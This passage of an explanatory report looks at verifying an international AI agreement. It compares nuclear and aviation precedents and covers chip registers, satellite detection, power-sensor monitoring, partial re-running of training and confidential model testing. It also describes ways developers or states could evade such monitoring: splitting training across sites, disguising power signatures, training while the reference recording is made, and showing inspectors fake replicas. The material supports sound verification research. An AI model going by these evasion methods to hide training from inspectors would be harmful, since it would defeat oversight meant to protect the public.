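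The political scientist Vadim Kozyulin, of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thinks verification is practically impossible. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that developers keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has vast numbers of users and that it spreads quickly into other systems. He was discussing calls for a comprehensive ban, and he is probably right about verifying one. An agency that covered only the most powerful models would have far fewer places to inspect. Guterres said in Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

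The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear technology. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Exporters of reactors and fuel generally require safeguards from their customers, and chip exporters could do the same. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China to stay ahead. China has little reason to accept inspections unless the United States offers to relax those controls, and it is building its own chip industry so that it can do without American approval.

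Rapid change makes any fixed threshold outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The IAEA needs at least 28 to 40 months to write a new safety guide. At Epoch's rate, the computing power needed would fall over that time to between one eleventh and one thirty-second of the original amount. A rule that covered only the largest training runs could therefore miss equally capable models by the time it took effect.

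Negotiators could deal with this by keeping the thresholds out of the AI treaty, as they did with the IAEA's significant quantities. The treaty could state its purpose and let a board change them by majority vote. Governments would have to trust the board with more power than the IAEA's has, because AI thresholds would change every year or two, while a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as in 1971.

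### What would countries get in return?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections gain access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agency would have less to offer in return, because companies already sell AI services in most countries and some developers give their models away.

Many countries still lack the means to use AI safely. Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents, while low-income countries have six. The UN panel reported in November that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages. An agency could offer testing, training and computing power in return for membership. But the countries that would gain most from this help are seldom the ones inspectors most need to visit. The United States and China can build their own models, so an agency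 would have to offer them something else.

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it first appears. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors, because a safeguards agreement obliges the state to make its companies cooperate. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also visit commercial chemical plants in many countries. But AI companies have more to lose from a leak, since an inspector who understood a new training method could take it to a rival without copying any files.

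An AI agency would have more trouble finding experts than the IAEA did. Governments employed many of the leading nuclear scientists when they founded the IAEA, whereas most leading AI researchers work for companies. The agency would have to hire people away from the developers it inspects, probably at much lower pay, or borrow them and accept the conflict of interest.

### Why the great powers agreed last time

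The IAEA exists partly because a more ambitious plan failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in a speech in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. Governments did not finish the standard safeguards agreement until 1971, more than 17 years after the speech.

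By then both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They could support inspections because the inspectors would mostly visit those other countries. The United States and China similarly share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, and a limited agreement on that seems possible. Slowing their own race would be much harder, because each would have to accept limits and believe that the other was keeping to them. The closest nuclear precedent for slowing the race is the arms treaties under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, without the IAEA's involvement.

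Governments that reject an AI agency today may accept one later. Governments rewrote nuclear safety standards after Fukushima and gave inspectors wider powers after discovering Iraq's secret programme. A serious AI accident could change minds in Washington and Beijing just as quickly, and governments would then act faster if they already had agreed tests and trained staff. This is a good reason to build the less controversial parts of an agency now.

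### Other models

| Design | Precedent | Position in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | UN climate panel | UN panel at work | Can't demand companies' data |
| Joint laboratory | CERN, ITER | No global laboratory | Cost and access to the best models |
| Sharing of benefits | IAEA technical aid | Proposals for a UN fund and shared chips | Attracts the wrong countries for inspection |
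| Certification of governments | Civil aviation | No certifying body; Macron wants conditions on market access | Importers must be willing to refuse products |
| International inspectors | IAEA | 32 states want to explore an institution that could enable verification | No American or Chinese consent |

For AI, the UN has borrowed most from climate science. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and its first report helped them agree on a climate treaty in 1992. Shared evidence can start negotiations, but it can't ensure that the resulting promises are strong enough. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since that treaty. The IPCC's full assessments also take five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The UN's AI panel finished its first report in less than five months and has begun issuing short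 briefs between reports.

A joint laboratory would let governments do research together instead of relying on companies. The usual precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members share the cost of machines that none would build alone. But CERN spends about $1.5 billion a year, less than half a percent of what five technology companies invested in 2025. A laboratory of that size could not compete with them at building the most powerful AI models. It could still study how to test and control models if the companies gave it access.

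ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, shows that rivals can share a laboratory. The United States, China, Russia and the EU all belong to it and have kept working together through the war in Ukraine. It also shows that such projects can be slow. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034.

Civil aviation offers the most useful model for the next few years because it doesn't need international inspectors inside companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards and audits national regulators, which check their own airlines and manufacturers. It cannot ground an aircraft, but its members can impose penalties. In May 2021 the US regulator judged that its Mexican counterpart did not meet the organisation's standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights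 to the United States until September 2023.

Trager and colleagues would apply this method to AI. A government would not have to share its companies' secrets abroad, because the agency would judge only whether the national regulator was competent. But a regulator can look competent and still approve whatever its most important company wants. The United States also helps to enforce the rules in aviation, but it could be the country that fails the audit in AI. Other governments would then have to give up American models or use them anyway, which would show that the certificate meant little.

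The 32 states that signed the September statement could start with a reward for developers instead of a ban. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models sold there to evaluate them for serious risks. If the signatories agreed on one set of tests and accepted each other's results, a developer could test a model once and sell it in all 32 states. American companies might welcome this even if their government did not. The tests would not cover a model that a company used only inside its own laboratories, and the signatories would need help from the American or Chinese government to learn that such a model existed.

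## What could inspectors check in an AI agreement?

Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre they know about and interview the people who work there. They can't yet prove what those chips have been computing, and they might never find a small data centre that a government wanted to hide.

The idea of checking compliance with an AI agreement through chips goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). He proposed monitoring only the specialised chips that developers need for large training runs, not ordinary computers. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep records showing how training had produced it. Governments would also track the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

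*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether the resulting models meet the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so the weakest one limits how well the whole system works.

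One proposal for verifying an AI agreement has six overlapping layers. Three are technical: records from the chips, taps on the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could set up the layers that rely on people fairly soon, but the technical ones need much more research.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
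|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply records | Who owns which chips, and where | Feasible for new chips, with gaps for old ones |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Usable above about 10 MW |
| On-site inspection | That declared chips are present and working | Usable now, but slow and intrusive |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
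| Records from the chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Early versions, probably hackable |
| Partial re-running | That a declared training run was real | Research stage |
| Tests of finished models | Some dangerous abilities | In use, but can't prove an ability is absent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false declarations | Usable now, reliability unknown |

### The size of a training run

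A compute threshold limits the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train a model. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which the United States briefly required companies to report training runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at best. If it averages 4×10¹⁴ in practice, a run at the limit takes:

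10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs to run about 32,000 chips for the whole period. At 1.4 kW a chip, including its share of the server and cooling, the site would draw about 45 MW. The real figure may be lower. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (2026) cites tests in which an H100 server rated at 10.2 kW never drew more than 8.4 kW. At that peak, with eight chips to a server and a tenth extra for cooling, the site would draw about 37 MW.

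Proposals differ on where the threshold should be. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals. Four of them would make training illegal above a set threshold, and these thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI because it fears human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's draft treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The run in the example is a hundred times the institute's limit, but a developer could get a licence for it under one of the other proposals.

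### Finding and counting the chips

Under the institute's draft, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' locations and, where available, serial numbers, and the government would update it every 90 days. New chips are fairly easy to add because few companies can make them. For example, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

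Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, report that investigators have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest with further work, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for about 30 runs the size of the example.

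Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of coolers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a state actively hid it.

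Inspectors can visit the sites they know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a recent American criminal case in which prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to test whether the machines work, in addition to reading the labels.

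Chips could also help verify their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald expect this method to be highly effective, but exporters do not yet use it to check compliance. It also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

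The institute's draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and at first the council would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious flaw in a treaty meant mainly to reassure the two countries about each other.

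### When a model needs less compute

| Change to the example | Chips | Power at each site | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 45 MW | Yes |
| Compute needed falls by half | 16,000 | 22.5 MW | Yes |
| Compute needed halves three times | 4,000 | 5.6 MW | Probably not |
| Training takes a year instead of 90 days | 7,900 | 11 MW | Only just |
| Five sites share the work | 32,000 in total | 9 MW | Probably not |

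Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result from a 10 MW site after about 16 months. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chips' performance per watt also increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. With both trends, a developer who always had the newest chips could get that result from a 10 MW site after about a year.

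A developer that splits training across several sites can hide the buildings more easily than the project itself. It still needs 32,000 chips, which would leave a large gap in a good register, and more staff in more places could reveal the project. The sites must also exchange data throughout the training. Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, so inspectors should not rely on satellites alone.

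The institute's 16-chip limit is meant to address this problem. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even under favourable assumptions, and about 200 years to complete the run in the example. But satellites cannot find a cluster that small. The draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, since otherwise developers could soon train dangerous models below the threshold. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea, and this one would affect many researchers who will never train a dangerous model.

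Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can keep a particular ability out of reach forever. Their more modest aim is to use inspections to understand the newest models early enough to prepare defences. Governments are much more likely to accept such inspections than a ban on research.

### Learning what the chips did

The same chips can train a new AI model or use an existing one to answer questions, which is called inference. The electric current they draw can help show which they are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. It was less accurate against some attempts to disguise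 training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that uses a recording of only the permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of tests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training without any sign of a problem.

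At the same rate, 32,000 chips would also produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for many chips raising the alarm at once, as should happen during a large training run.

A simpler option would be to detect AI training with a single meter on the site's power supply. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so its power demand rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. Over a day, it detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise tested. In small-scale tests, that disguise made training use about two to four times as much compute. Nobody has tested the method at a real data centre, where batteries may smooth out the rhythm.

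The same three researchers found that power readings reveal much less about how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), they measured Nvidia's older A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which chips process faster. It fell to 5.9% if inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. Even so, if that lower figure also held for H100s, a site with 220,000 of them could still hide the whole run in the example.

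Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the site's connection to the outside world. The records could later be used as evidence to check declarations.

The chips could give the most detailed evidence. A chip that runs only approved system software could sign a certificate listing the code and data used to produce a model. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a determined state. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break the protection on an Intel security component. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

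Inspectors can re-run part of a training job so that they don't have to trust the developer's chips. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random. For each one, they start from the copy saved at the beginning of the interval and repeat the training on their own chips. The result should closely match the next saved copy.

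Suppose the developer divides the run in the example into 1,000 equal intervals and falsifies 100 of them. Inspectors who re-run 22 have a 90% chance of choosing at least one false interval. This takes 2.2% of the original compute, or about 64 days on 1,000 chips. A developer might still be able to fake results that pass the test, so researchers are working on further checks. Re-running also can't reveal a training run that the developer never declared.

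### Testing models and talking to staff

Governments care about what a model can do, and a compute threshold is only a substitute for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. Inspectors can test a finished model, for example on whether it helps people make biological weapons. Finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence of danger, but not finding one is weaker evidence of safety, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Inspectors must also make sure the developer gives them the same model it uses.

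Staff can reveal things that no instrument would detect. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95%. With 30 people it would be 26%, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. A government running a secret project would also choose loyal people and watch them closely.

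The institute's draft is meant to encourage whistleblowing by allowing anonymous reports, cancelling confidentiality agreements that forbid them, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures need no new technology, so governments could adopt them first.

### How chips differ from plutonium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Operators of a large reprocessing plant can't account for every kilogram of plutonium, but each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so inspectors can establish exactly how many a storage site contains.

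A dangerous number of chips is much harder to define than a dangerous amount of plutonium. The IAEA can use 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. No fixed amount of compute separates harmless models from dangerous ones, since one developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a harmless model while another trains a dangerous one with less. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell as fast as the compute needed for a given AI ability, 8 kg today would become 300 grams in three years.

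Nuclear inspectors can detect stolen plutonium as a shortfall in the accounts if enough of it is missing. A chip inventory wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model, because all the chips would still be in their registered locations. Counting chips can therefore help prevent forbidden training, but it can't show who has the model afterwards.

Past nuclear work is also easier to detect than past AI training. Inspectors can find uranium particles in a room years after the equipment has gone, but no trace of a training run remains on a chip once new data has overwritten its memory. Shavit's snapshots would leave such a trace, if the chip's owner could not tamper with them.

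### Protecting secrets

AI companies would resist any inspection that might expose their models or training methods. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests in a secure room. The inspectors would provide and guard the computers, while the host would control everything that leaves the room. The model would be tested inside, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. A thousand yes-or-no answers can reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits.

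Reporting only a pass or fail protects the model but makes the result harder to defend. After a "fail", other governments have to decide whether to accuse a country without having seen the evidence. Inspectors would probably need a way to show those governments more after a serious finding, with the host's consent or under rules agreed in advance.

The host might also suspect that the monitoring equipment contains hidden tools for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, both sides could use the same simple, published design and take apart randomly chosen devices. Military data centres are even harder to inspect. The institute's draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Armies would probably insist on this, but it would give a government an obvious place to break the rules.

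### What a pilot would have to show

The UK AI Security Institute has run a small pilot of confidential safety tests of AI models with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. The next step should be a trial of the whole process at a working data centre, because laboratory results may not hold there. Kimpson's tests, for example, used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

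A separate team should start undeclared training runs without telling the inspectors when they will start or how they are disguised. If the inspectors catch 30 out of 30, they can be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten similar runs. The trial should also measure false alarms, costs and delays to the host's normal work. Meanwhile, the host's security experts should try to steal information through the monitoring equipment, and the inspectors' experts should try to make it give false readings.

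A trial between friendly countries could settle most of the technical questions but not whether rivals would trust the results. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An inspection would require far more trust, but each country could begin by opening one data centre with older chips and a published model, where few secrets would be at risk. Neither would learn much from this about the other's undeclared sites, so both would still depend on their intelligence agencies and on people willing to talk about those sites.
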